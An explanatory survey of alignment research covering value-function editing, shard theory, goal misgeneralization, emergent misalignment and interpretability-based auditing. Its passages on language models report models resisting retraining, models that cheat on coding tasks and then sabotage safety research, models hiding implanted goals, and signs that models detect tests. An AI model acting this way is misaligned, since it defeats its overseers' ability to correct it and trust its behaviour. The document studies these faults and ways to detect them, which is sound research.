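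Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, thinks proxy matching is on the right track and describes his own proposals as very similar. His main doubt is whether people know enough to use it. He expects human social instincts to involve something like 30 separate innate reactions, where Cannell seems to expect about five, and he thinks existing research mostly fails to explain how they work. These details matter because an AI could represent other people's feelings accurately and still respond to them in the wrong way. In Byrnes's account, seeing someone punched in the stomach briefly activates some of the same reactions as being punched. The observer may then feel concern or, if the victim is a rival, pleasure, depending on which circuit receives that signal.

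Byrnes also questions whether the AI should aim to empower people. Cannell proposes this goal because having more options helps people get what they want, whatever that is. But people eventually give up options for things they value, as when someone spends their savings on a long holiday. An AI that always aimed to increase people's future options would have a reason to stop them, or to remove their desire for the holiday. Cannell replied that the AI should learn people's short-term wishes directly and pursue empowerment only for the long term. This helps in cases like the holiday, but it brings back some of the detailed value learning that empowerment was supposed to avoid.

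### Byrnes's plan for editing a value function

Proxy matching lets a circuit find the concept automatically. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like AGI* (2023), Byrnes considers having people find it instead. His first example is a person whose greatest hero says the moon is wonderful. The person begins to like the moon, which makes moon posters and a career as an astronaut more attractive and a supervillain's plan to blow up the moon more upsetting. Byrnes explains this with a value function that scores a thought by combining the scores of its parts, so raising the score of "moon" changes the score of every thought that contains it.

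His plan does the same with the concept of human flourishing:

1. Train the system in the usual way until it understands the concept. It could begin with passive prediction, and its builders could keep it in a confined environment.
2. Find the pattern of activity that represents the concept, for example by recording what is active when someone in a video says "human flourishing".
3. Check that the pattern represents flourishing itself, and not a person saying the words or a video of a person saying them.
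4. Edit the value function to give this pattern a very high score, and set the other scores to zero or let them fade.
5. Let the system give new scores to whatever it finds useful for promoting flourishing.

The fifth step is necessary because a system that valued only flourishing would have to work out why it should recharge its battery each time the battery ran low. Brains seem to avoid this by passing some of a goal's value on to the things that lead to it. Suppose flourishing has a value of 10, and anything that leads to a goal gets 80% of that goal's value. Curing a disease then gets 8, running a laboratory to find the cure gets 6.4, and raising money for the laboratory gets about 5.1.

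The system's code doesn't distinguish means from ends, so it might later decide it cares about the laboratory for its own sake. Byrnes hopes that flourishing will win because it keeps the highest score. The outcome depends on how the scores combine. If a plan gets the average score of its parts, no plan made up only of means can outscore flourishing. If the scores simply add up, running a laboratory and raising money together score 11.5, more than flourishing alone.

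The plan does deal with one common worry, that the system might deceive itself into believing that everyone is flourishing. The system would have to plan the deception first, and its current values would give that plan a low score because it wouldn't help anyone flourish, just as someone who loves the moon wouldn't arrange to believe that a paper circle on the ceiling is the moon.

Byrnes chose human flourishing because it is a single concept connected to recognisable situations. He considered coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer, but doubted that anyone could recognise an example of it. He calls the plan mediocre because he sees no strong reason to believe it would work, though he also sees none to believe it would fail.

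### The timing window

The plan faces Bostrom's timing problem, because the edit has to happen after the system understands the concept but before it can resist. Byrnes hopes there will be a gap between the two points and suggests passive learning and confinement as ways to widen it.

Builders also have to notice that the window is open. If it lasts six days and they inspect the system every ten, they have a 40% chance of missing it. Saved copies reduce this risk, because the builders could return to an earlier version if the latest one had grown too capable. That works only if they realise they have missed the window, and a system that can resist an edit might also be able to hide that it understands the concept.

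One successful edit may not be enough either, because the system keeps learning and its concepts can change while the edited scores stay attached to the old patterns. If people need to reattach the scores to the right concepts a year later, they may no longer be able to.

### The first-person problem

Corrigibility might be a safer choice than human flourishing because people could still correct mistakes in the plan, but the concept is harder to find in the system. People can identify "human flourishing" while the system watches videos. To identify "I am being corrigible and helpful", they would have to record which patterns are active when the system is sincerely helpful, and its behaviour would look the same if it were only pretending.

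Using examples of other people doesn't solve the problem. Suppose developers label every scene in which one character deceives another, then give deception a very low score. They want the system to avoid deceiving people, but it may instead try to eliminate deception by anyone, perhaps by monitoring everyone's conversations or preventing people from speaking at all.

Developers could instead let the system act, then label its actions themselves. This teaches it about its own behaviour, but they can label only the lies they catch, so it may learn to dislike getting caught rather than lying itself. Better tools for reading its internal states would help, because they might show how it represents itself. Byrnes also hopes that research on social instincts will help, since people do make this kind of transfer from others to themselves. For example, someone whose friends all wear green lipstick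 often ends up wanting to wear it too.

### When concepts split

Before hospitals had ventilators, a person's heart and brain stopped working at nearly the same time, so nobody had to decide which one the word "death" referred to. Ventilators can keep the heart beating after the brain has stopped working, so people had to choose. Human flourishing now goes with health, friendship, freedom and being biologically human, but new technology could separate these too, and a system might have to choose between them.

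Byrnes gives examples of how that could go wrong. The system might stop people from improving their own bodies and minds because the result wouldn't match its idea of a human. It might freeze society as it is now, or decide that simulated people in a computer game fit the concept better than anything it could achieve with real ones. His plan includes no way to control this choice, and he says it relies on hoping for the best.

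He is more optimistic about detecting a split than about resolving one. If a system has separate detectors for honesty, helpfulness and harm, they might begin to disagree in unusual ways. Its judgement of a plan might also swing back and forth as it considered different aspects. Builders could make it reject any plan that produced these signs. But if this left the system unable to do anything useful, they would be tempted to make it less cautious until it worked, which might remove the protection.

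The system could also ask people what they meant, as the help-seeking agents described earlier do. But "asking people" is also a concept that can split. For example, the system would have to decide whether a leading question counts as asking, and what to do if its supervisor is drunk. If wanting to seek clarification is one of the system's learned values, it can't serve as an independent check on those values.

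### Turner's diamonds and Soares's reply

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Turner proposed a way to create lasting values in an AI without editing them directly. His example is an AI that makes a lot of diamonds. Diamonds stand in for human values because they are much easier to define, so a method that fails for diamonds will probably fail for kindness. Byrnes describes the approach as guessing what an immature AI is thinking in different situations and timing rewards to encourage the right motives.

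Turner mainly claims that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to the rewarded action, rather than being the AI's goal. In his scenario, the AI first learns by prediction until it has a concept of diamonds. Its trainers then reward it for getting to diamonds, while it still knows little about its own training. If the thought "there's a diamond over there" led it to act, the reward makes that thought more likely to guide its next action. As the AI becomes more capable, it realises that further training could change what it cares about, and it protects its interest in diamonds.

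This makes the early rewards very important. The trainers must instil the right motive while the AI is immature, but they don't need a reward that remains accurate for a superintelligence. They also give up the ability to revise the AI's goals later, because the plan relies on the AI protecting its goals from change, which also makes a wrong goal hard to remove.

Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, replied the same month in *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem* (2022). Shard theory is Turner's view that values are many separate influences on decisions, each strengthened by past rewards. Soares made several objections:

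- Training on diamonds alone would produce an unintelligent robot that moves towards diamonds. To make it intelligent, people would have to reward it on other tasks, and those rewards would create other goals.
- Even the diamond training could produce an interest in glittering things, stones cut in certain ways or being near diamonds.
- When the AI became able to reflect, it would have to settle conflicts among these goals, and small differences in how it did so could lead to very different final values.

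Pretraining on text has weakened Soares's first objection, because language models become fairly capable before developers reward them for anything. But developers now also use a lot of reinforcement learning to improve models at tasks such as programming, the kind of training he worried about. Researchers can test his second objection in small systems.

### Goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization happens when a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its trainers intended. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent still jumped over obstacles skilfully but often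 ignored the coin and ran to the end.

The agent received the reward only for getting the coin, so the reward was correct in every training level. But "get the coin" and "go right" always led to the same behaviour in those levels, so the training didn't distinguish them. Putting the coin in a random place in even a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common. This supports Soares's point about correlated goals, but it also suggests a remedy when people know which goals they need to separate.

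The agent probably lacked a good reason to single out the coin as a concept, so CoinRun is a weak test of Turner's proposal, which begins with a system that already understands diamonds. Later work found similar failures in more capable systems. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) taught a language model to evaluate sums such as x + y by asking for the values it didn't know. Every example contained at least one unknown value. When they gave the model a sum with no unknowns, it often asked a needless question before answering. The model presumably knew how to add the numbers, but it had also learned from the examples to always ask something.

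*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. It reports that the agent pursued several goals depending on the situation. Eleven of the network's channels tracked the location of the cheese, and by changing them the researchers could redirect the agent to other locations, though only partly, because the network represented the goal in several places. This is a small-scale version of the edit that Byrnes imagines.

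### How far the analogy carries to language models

Like the system Byrnes describes, language models have concepts such as human flourishing before developers shape their values, so they have already completed the first step of his plan. But researchers have observed a model resisting retraining, so developers can't assume that they will still be able to change a model's values if they wait.

The analogy is weaker on where the values are stored. Byrnes's plan needs a value function that people can edit separately from the world-model. Some methods train a language model alongside a separate network that estimates future reward, but developers normally discard that network before deploying the model. The remaining model mixes knowledge and motives in a single set of parameters. Developers therefore usually change its values through further training, which doesn't let them choose the concept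 that the new values attach to.

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly this can go. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of writing insecure code without telling the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave people. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, so the difference probably came from what writing it implied about the model's intentions.

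Similarly, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to sabotage safety research. When told during training that cheating was acceptable, the models still cheated, but their other bad behaviour largely disappeared.

Unlike a newly hatched chick, a language model can be told during training what that training means. This gives developers a way to influence which concept a reward strengthens without first finding that concept in the network. They still have to judge the result mainly from behaviour, so they can't be sure, for example, that the model has learned to care about honesty instead of about appearing honest.

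## Reading what the system has learned with automated interpretability

People can't judge a system's values reliably from its behaviour alone, so they also have to look inside it. Interpretability is the study of what a neural network's internal states represent. Automated interpretability uses other AI systems for much of this work, because a large network has far more parts than people could examine.

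Such readings would help with bootstrapping in three ways. Before people attach a value to a concept such as human flourishing, they could confirm that the system has the concept and find where the system represents it. They could compare the system before and after an increase in capability, since its reasons may change even when its behaviour doesn't. They would also have better evidence than behaviour alone when deciding whether to correct the system.

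### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called activations, each from a unit called a neuron. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so people can rarely learn much from a single one.

Researchers think networks store more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own pattern, called a feature, across many neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the patterns are (1, 0) for dogs, (0, 1) for contracts and (0.7, 0.7) for music. An activation of (0.7, 0.7) could mean music, or it could mean a moderate amount of both dogs and contracts. If the network uses only a few concepts at a time, music is the better guess, because it explains the activation with one feature instead of two.

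A sparse autoencoder makes this kind of guess on a large scale. It is a small network that learns to reproduce the activations by passing them through a much wider layer, where only a few units can be active at once. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, mostly used 64 hidden units for every number in the activations and let 32 units be active at a time across the whole layer. Each hidden unit is a candidate feature. There may be tens of thousands of them, and somebody still has to work out what each one means.

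### Explaining, simulating and scoring

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had one language model explain the neurons of another. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to study GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. For each neuron, the procedure was:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. Show GPT-4 these examples and ask for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
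3. Give only the explanation to a simulator, also GPT-4, which predicts the neuron's activation on each token of some test text.
4. Score the explanation by how well the predictions correlate with the real activations.

Suppose GPT-4 first explains a neuron as "words for dogs" and then revises this to "words for pets". On five tokens, the invented results are:

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "dogs" | Predicted from "pets" |
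|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| puppy | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| cat | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| table | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| wolf | 1 | 5 | 0 |

If p is a prediction, a is a real activation, and p̄ and ā are their averages, the score is

Σ(p − p̄)(a − ā) / √(Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(a − ā)²).

The score is 40 / √(100 × 46) = 0.59 for "dogs" and 70 / √(120 × 46) = 0.94 for "pets". A perfect match would score 1, and predictions unrelated to the neuron would score about 0.

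OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations scoring at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons weren't very interesting. The scores were low partly because the researchers were explaining single neurons. According to the lecture notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), single neurons in one layer scored 0.147 on average, while patterns that the researchers had optimised to be explainable scored 0.718. The notes also report that scores fell sharply as the model under study got larger. This is a problem for bootstrapping, which most needs good explanations when the system is most capable.

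People also can't tell from a high score what a neuron does. For example, a neuron that responds to full stops might be preparing the model to write a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. Bills and colleagues had a stricter test, which replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the model's output changed, but it took too much computation to use widely. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-4 explanations more strictly and found high error rates even among the most confident ones, and little evidence that the neurons had the causal role the explanations implied.

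Later systems let the explainer run experiments. MAIA, which Atkinson and Feucht also describe, studies vision models by proposing what a neuron responds to, generating or editing images to test that idea, and repeating the process. In tests on artificial neurons with known meanings, human judges slightly preferred its explanations to ones people wrote.

### Asking questions about activations

Explaining neurons one at a time is a slow way to find out whether a model is hiding something. With LatentQA, researchers instead train a language model to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) trained such models on a wider range of tasks and tested them on questions unlike those they were trained on.

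An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. The researchers write a question with a placeholder in it, then add an activation v from the studied model to the oracle's own activation h at that point:

h′ = h + |h| × v/|v|.

Dividing by |v| removes the activation's original size, and multiplying by |h| gives it the size the oracle normally handles. The oracle learned from about a million examples with known answers. The tasks were to describe instructions the model was following, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and predict the words before or after the point where the activations came from.

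The researchers then tried the oracles on models that others had trained to keep secrets. In one test, a model helped the user guess a word but never said it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that followed hidden, encoded instructions, the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method of any kind on three of four tasks.

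Some of this success could come from an oracle recovering the original text and reasoning from that, in which case people could learn just as much from the transcript. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented biographies, then gave the oracle activations from a sentence containing only the person's name. With open models, the oracle correctly answered questions about the person, such as their favourite food, about 14% of the time, up from about 5% without oracle training. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, the figure was 35%. The oracle could therefore read some knowledge that wasn't in the text, but it missed most of it.

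An oracle can also compare two versions of a model. The researchers subtracted a model's activations before extra training from those afterwards, and asked the oracle about the difference. For models trained to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous sports advice, the oracle's answers typically identified the subject of the training but not that anything was wrong with the model. Most of these models behaved normally on other subjects, so there may have been little more to find. Even so, people comparing a system before and after a capability step need to know both what a change concerns and whether it is bad.

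Oracles often guess wrong, and because nobody trained them to express uncertainty, they answer even when they have little evidence. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists vagueness and invented details among their faults, and proposes training on better conversations and using activations from several layers at once as partial remedies.

### Descriptions that turn back into activations

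Training an oracle requires questions whose answers people already know, but nobody has a set of known answers about what a model represents internally. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The description earns a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original.

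They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (error of the rebuilt activation / error of always guessing the average activation).

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the rebuilt activation has an error of 3, the result is 0.7. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. But this measure doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. The researchers kept the descriptions readable by starting training from summaries of text and penalising large departures from that starting point.

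The descriptions still contain made-up details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might include a particular king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears at several neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and check them by other means.

One check is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a carrot, and the description suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and pushed the model in the direction of the difference between them. The model then stopped ending on "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house", though the edit worked only about half the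 time and some of the verses were odd.

The method has also helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred the user was really a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

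These descriptions can also suggest that a model suspects it is being tested, even when its answer doesn't mention this. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the system knows that people are watching. Nobody can check such a reading directly, but if it is accurate, it should vary with the situation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found more signs of suspicion in tests than in ordinary use, and fewer when they made the tests more realistic.

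### Words the model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic researchers published in July 2026, describes a method that doesn't rely on another AI to write the reading. The Jacobian lens looks for concepts that a model could easily put into words. It works like this:

1. For each layer, calculate how a small change in an activation would affect the final layer, at that token and at later ones.
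2. Average the result over 1,000 varied prompts to get one matrix, J, for that layer.
3. Multiply a new activation by J and pass the result to the model's normal output stage, which ranks every token in its vocabulary.

The averaging separates a general readiness to mention something from the use of a word in one particular sentence. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect, its readings included "halfway" and "done" while it wrote only the numbers.

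The researchers used the lens to compare training stages of a model from MacDiarmid and colleagues' work that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. They gave each version 40 ordinary coding requests and counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" among the top ten readings. When they made the answer begin with "I", the normal model showed essentially none of these words. The words were already common after training on invented documents about cheating, became more common after reinforcement learning on coding, and became less common but did not disappear after later safety training. None of the versions showed the signal on requests unrelated to coding, so a check of ordinary conversation would have missed it.

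In another comparison, a person says that their pain has gone after taking Tylenol. When the dose was 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, the readings in the finished model included "unsafe" and "dangerous" while it was still processing the person's message. When the dose was normal, they included "safe". In the base model, which had not yet had assistant training, the readings were words such as "pain" and "feels" for both doses. This suggests that the training led the model to assess how dangerous the situation was, which is close to what people would want to confirm after teaching a system values.

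The lens can also reveal a conflict that doesn't show in the model's behaviour. When the researchers forced Sonnet 4.5 to begin an answer by choosing an option it had previously rejected, it went on to argue for that option 88% of the time. Yet the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens readings just after the choice, far more than when they forced it to choose the option it preferred.

However, the standard lens finds only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. The researchers also knew which faults they were looking for. In a model trained to exploit errors in the reward system, "reward" and "bias" appeared in the readings even on unrelated questions, but did not appear in a normal model. An auditor who didn't know about the fault might have overlooked two common words in a long list.

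### Auditing agents

People can leave much of that searching to an auditing agent, an AI system that questions a model, reads its activations, and forms and tests theories. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which Anthropic published in July 2025, describes three. The first had to discover a hidden goal in the same reward-exploiting model. Working alone, it succeeded 13% of the time, partly because it got stuck on its early theories. Running many copies and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

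The second agent wrote tests for a behaviour the researchers specified, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. The third looked for unspecified problems by holding hundreds of conversations. It found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours, though people then had to review many suspicious transcripts. The researchers had used the hidden-goal test while developing the first agent, so that agent's score may be too high.

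A larger test gives a less favourable picture of interpretability tools. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, created 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and trained them not to admit to these. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right:

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
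|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model's answer must follow | 51.6% |
| Activations changed to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

In each of the last four rows, the agent could also hold ordinary conversations. The three most successful tools work entirely through text. Tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training in concealment. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any type of model, while activation oracles beat ordinary conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

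Some tools gave accurate clues when tested separately but didn't help the agent. The agent might use the tools too little, fail to separate useful clues from noise, or miss what the clues imply. A more capable agent could do better with the same tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their written descriptions helped agents with the hidden-goal test, even without access to the training data that had caused the problem. But researchers implanted the faults in these tests on purpose. An accidental fault may be less distinct, and nobody knows in advance that it is there.

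### Retargeting the search

The most ambitious use of interpretability is to change a system's goal directly. The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed this in 2022 and called it "retarget the search". His proposal depends on a capable AI containing a general-purpose search process, a part that can take almost any goal and look for ways to achieve it. If people could find this part, and find a suitable goal among the AI's own concepts, they could give the search that goal. Similarly, a driver can enter a new destination in a navigation app without changing the map or the method of finding routes.

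Byrnes's edit raises a concept's score in the value function, whereas Wentworth would replace the search's target. Wentworth's approach would suit bootstrapping because people could start with a modest target, such as following the overseer's instructions, and replace it as the system acquired better concepts and their tools improved. In theory, each replacement would leave the system's knowledge and abilities intact, so people wouldn't have to train the new goal by reward and hope it generalised properly.

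Nobody has shown that today's language models contain a single search process that keeps its goal in one place. The small experiments suggest a more complicated structure. The maze-solving network described earlier had no single place for its goal. The edit from rabbit to mouse worked about half the time, and the researchers suggest that the plan might be spread over several tokens or have more influence at another layer.

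A successful edit could also be dangerous if people had slightly misread the system. For example, a pattern they took to mean "the overseer is satisfied" might really mean "the overseer says they are satisfied". Before connecting a proposed target to anything, people would have to check it in cases where only one of these is true, such as when an overseer lies to be polite.

### Good scores from random networks

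Explanations should score much lower when there is nothing meaningful to explain. To test whether they do, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. A language model explained 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the explanations to judge whether marked tokens had activated each feature. The score was the chance of ranking a correct example above an incorrect one, so guessing would give 0.5.

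The random networks often scored about as well as the trained ones, especially for the larger models. Scores dropped to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random input every time it appeared.

However, the features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while those in trained networks became more varied in the later layers. This probably explains the high scores. A random network may contain a feature that responds only to the word "honest", and the explanation "the word honest" would predict it perfectly. But the network has learned nothing about honesty, so people who attached a value to that feature would be attaching it only to the word.

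A good score isn't enough to establish that a feature matters, though the result doesn't mean that features in trained networks are meaningless. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running the same procedure on a randomized copy of the network for comparison and measuring how abstract the features are. People would also need to change the feature and check that the system's decisions change as expected.

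### Concepts that the readings miss

Each method can miss some of what the system has learned. Sparse autoencoders can fail to give an important concept its own feature, and it is hard to predict which concepts they will miss. OpenAI warned that a neuron might represent something that people have no word for. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training can give an oracle blind spots for particular concepts, so its answer may leave out information that is present in the activations.

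A reading that finds nothing therefore proves little. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a system has a hidden goal, and their auditing agents would find such a goal 42% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the agents find nothing, the chance of a hidden goal is still

(0.1 × 0.58) / (0.1 × 0.58 + 0.9) = 6%.

Repeating the same audit may not reduce it much further, because copies of one agent with the same tools tend to miss the same things. Using a different method would help more.

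### Labels that expire

All these problems are harder in a system that keeps learning. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes supports interpretability research but warns against relying on it for four reasons:

- Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words, such as the thousands of habits that make a salesperson charming.
- Even if people can understand one concept by careful study, a system may have millions.
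- The system's concepts and desires keep changing, so people may have to pause it again and again to study them.
- A competitor that doesn't pause could get ahead.

Automation helps most with the second problem. OpenAI's procedure produced an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, which people could hardly have done by hand, though most of the explanations were poor. Automation helps less with the third problem. Suppose a system has a million labelled concepts and 1% of them change each day. If a person needs one minute to check a label, checking each day's changes would take about 167 hours. An AI could check them faster, but somebody would still have to decide what to do about each important change, and the system might have acted on a new meaning before anyone noticed.

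However, labels don't become useless as soon as the system changes. Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle only on the original model, yet it could still read versions that had been trained further. Those versions differed in a few narrow ways, so the result is weak evidence about an agent that has been learning for a year. Byrnes also thinks it doesn't matter whether a brain-like system would be easier to read than a language model, because people would have to deal with his four problems either way.

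People could test for outdated labels by repeating the simulation and scoring steps on new activations. If an explanation once scored 0.9 and now scores 0.3, the label no longer describes what the system is using. This test could miss some changes, because a feature for "consent" might respond to familiar examples as before but respond differently to a new kind of case. The test text would therefore have to include the situations that the system's new abilities have made possible.

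### When the reader is also an AI

An activation oracle is usually a copy of the model it reads, with some further training, and so are both halves of a natural language autoencoder. If the original has a distorted idea of honesty, its copy may describe that idea as honesty without reporting the distortion. Developers could use an older model that they trust more, but its explanations may be less accurate. Karvonen and colleagues cite evidence that models explain their own computations better than other models do.

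The reader can also have ordinary biases. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in a test or in real use. The researchers ask the question with the answers in both orders and average the results, because the oracle might favour whichever answer it saw last.

People therefore need checks that don't depend on the reader's honesty. They can implant a known fact in a model and see whether the reader finds it, predict what the model will do when they change its activations, or look for a cause in the training data, as the researchers did with the Russian answers. These checks are easiest when people can recognise a right answer. For a concept that only the AI understands, they would need another AI to judge the reading, which is one reason AI systems doing alignment research have to be trustworthy.

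### Training on the readings

Once developers can read signs of deception, they may want to penalise those signs in training. This might correct the motive before it leads to harm, and a system that never learned to deceive would be safer than one that people had to watch.

The objection to penalising a system during training for what an interpretability tool reads is Goodhart's law. The penalty favours any change that improves the reading, whether or not the system becomes more honest. If the reading improves but the system's honesty does not, developers lose their warning of the problem, and later audits with the same tool will look reassuring. Many researchers would therefore keep at least some readings out of training and use them only for testing.

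In the July 2026 work on the Jacobian lens, researchers tried a less direct approach. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to describe ethical principles when interrupted during a task and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better in uninterrupted tasks, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens readings. Suppressing these representations largely undid the improvement, which suggests that they were influencing the model's behaviour. The training never rewarded the readings themselves, but it taught the model to be ready to say those words, which is what the lens measures. Finding "honest" in the readings after this training is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than finding it before.

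Keeping a reading out of training doesn't fully protect it either, because developers also use it to choose which models to keep. Suppose every new version of a system has the same hidden fault and an independent 10% chance of passing the audit anyway. Developers who retrain until a version passes have an 88% chance of finding one within 20 attempts, and it will still have the fault. They can reduce this risk by using the reading to find the cause of a failure, repairing it, and testing the result with a method they didn't use in the repair.

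## Making the overseer stronger along with the system

An overseer may know how to check a system's work but lack the time to do it. Someone who reviews 100 lines of code an hour would need 10,000 hours, or about five working years, to review a million-line program. The problem gets worse as systems become more capable, because their work becomes longer and harder to follow while the people judging it stay the same. Several proposals therefore strengthen the overseer along with the system, usually by letting people use a system they already trust to help judge the next one.

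### Using time to make up for intelligence

Paul Christiano's work on this problem began with approval-directed agents, which take whichever action they expect their overseer to rate most highly. Such an agent needs an overseer with very good judgement, and Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* describes a way to get one. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee an agent slightly smarter than itself, which can then oversee one slightly smarter still. Similarly, a decent chess player with an hour to think can often find the flaw in a move that a better player chose in ten seconds.

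In Arbital's example, the overseer is a person called Hugh and the agent is an AI called Arthur. The training works like this:

1. Arthur proposes an action.
2. In a random share of cases, the procedure stops and asks Hugh to rate the action. He can consult Arthur before he answers.
3. A model learns from Hugh's answers to predict his ratings, and it rates the other proposals.
4. As Arthur improves, its advice to Hugh improves, and so do the ratings that train it.

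If Arthur proposes 10,000 actions and Hugh rates 1% of them, Hugh gives only 100 ratings. Arthur starts with very little knowledge, so Hugh makes the early ratings himself and gets more help from Arthur over time. This gradual start keeps the definition from being circular, even though Arthur's advice to Hugh is also an action that Hugh could rate with Arthur's help. According to Arbital, the process should continue until Arthur is limited by the available technology rather than by Hugh's ability to oversee it.

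The weakness is that Arthur helps produce the ratings that train it. If Hugh and Arthur both wrongly believe that a drug is safe, consulting Arthur will only make Hugh more confident.

### Amplify, distil, repeat

Christiano developed this idea into an algorithm called ALBA. A person sets the reward for a fast but limited agent. People then give that agent more time or more copies of itself, which makes it slower but more capable. This stronger version sets the reward for the next agent.

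His later version is known as iterated amplification. Amplification means making a trusted but weak overseer more capable with time, copies or tools. Distillation means training a single fast system to do what the slow, amplified overseer does. If H is the human and A is the current system, each round replaces A as follows:

A ← Distil(Amplify(H, A)).

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post that summarises the scheme, illustrates it with a personal assistant. A person first trains an assistant to imitate how they would do the job. They then run many copies of it, asking one to schedule meetings, another to order lunch and another to balance the client's budget. With this help, the person makes better decisions than they could alone. The next assistant learns to reproduce those decisions quickly, and the person uses copies of it in the next round.

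DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar way. Its neural network suggested moves, a slow search used the network to look further ahead and find better ones, and the network then learned to predict the search's choices. But the rules of Go determine who wins, so the results of games could reveal bad moves. Only the judgement of the people involved can settle whether an assistant has understood a person's values.

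A commenter on the post worked out how quickly the scheme could grow. Suppose the first system is useless, and in each round one human works with two copies of the current system. The system then imitates one person after the first round, three after the second and seven after the third, or 2ⁿ − 1 people after n rounds. It imitates 1,023 people by round 10 and more than a million by round 20. Nobody has to assemble these groups, because each distilled system takes the place of the group it imitates.

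The post assumes that the first assistant has nearly human-level abilities, but another commenter called this misleading, citing a discussion that included Christiano. The scheme can start with something much weaker, which suits a project that begins with a deliberately limited system.

### What each round has to preserve

The post lists three conditions that seem necessary, though probably not sufficient:

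- Distillation preserves alignment. The trained system behaves as its overseer would have, without acquiring new aims or losing any of what the overseer values.
- Amplification preserves alignment. A team of well-behaved copies doesn't do something that none of its members would have done.
- Some people can keep improving without limit. With enough time, memory and assistants, they could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve.

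Teams can easily break the second condition. Suppose one copy writes 50 honest versions of an advertisement, a second measures which gets the most clicks, and a third asks for more like the winner. After enough rounds, the team may produce a manipulative advertisement, even though each copy did a reasonable job. The third condition is a strong claim about people, and a commenter asked whether anyone had studied it. It would fail if some problems can't be divided into parts that a person can understand.

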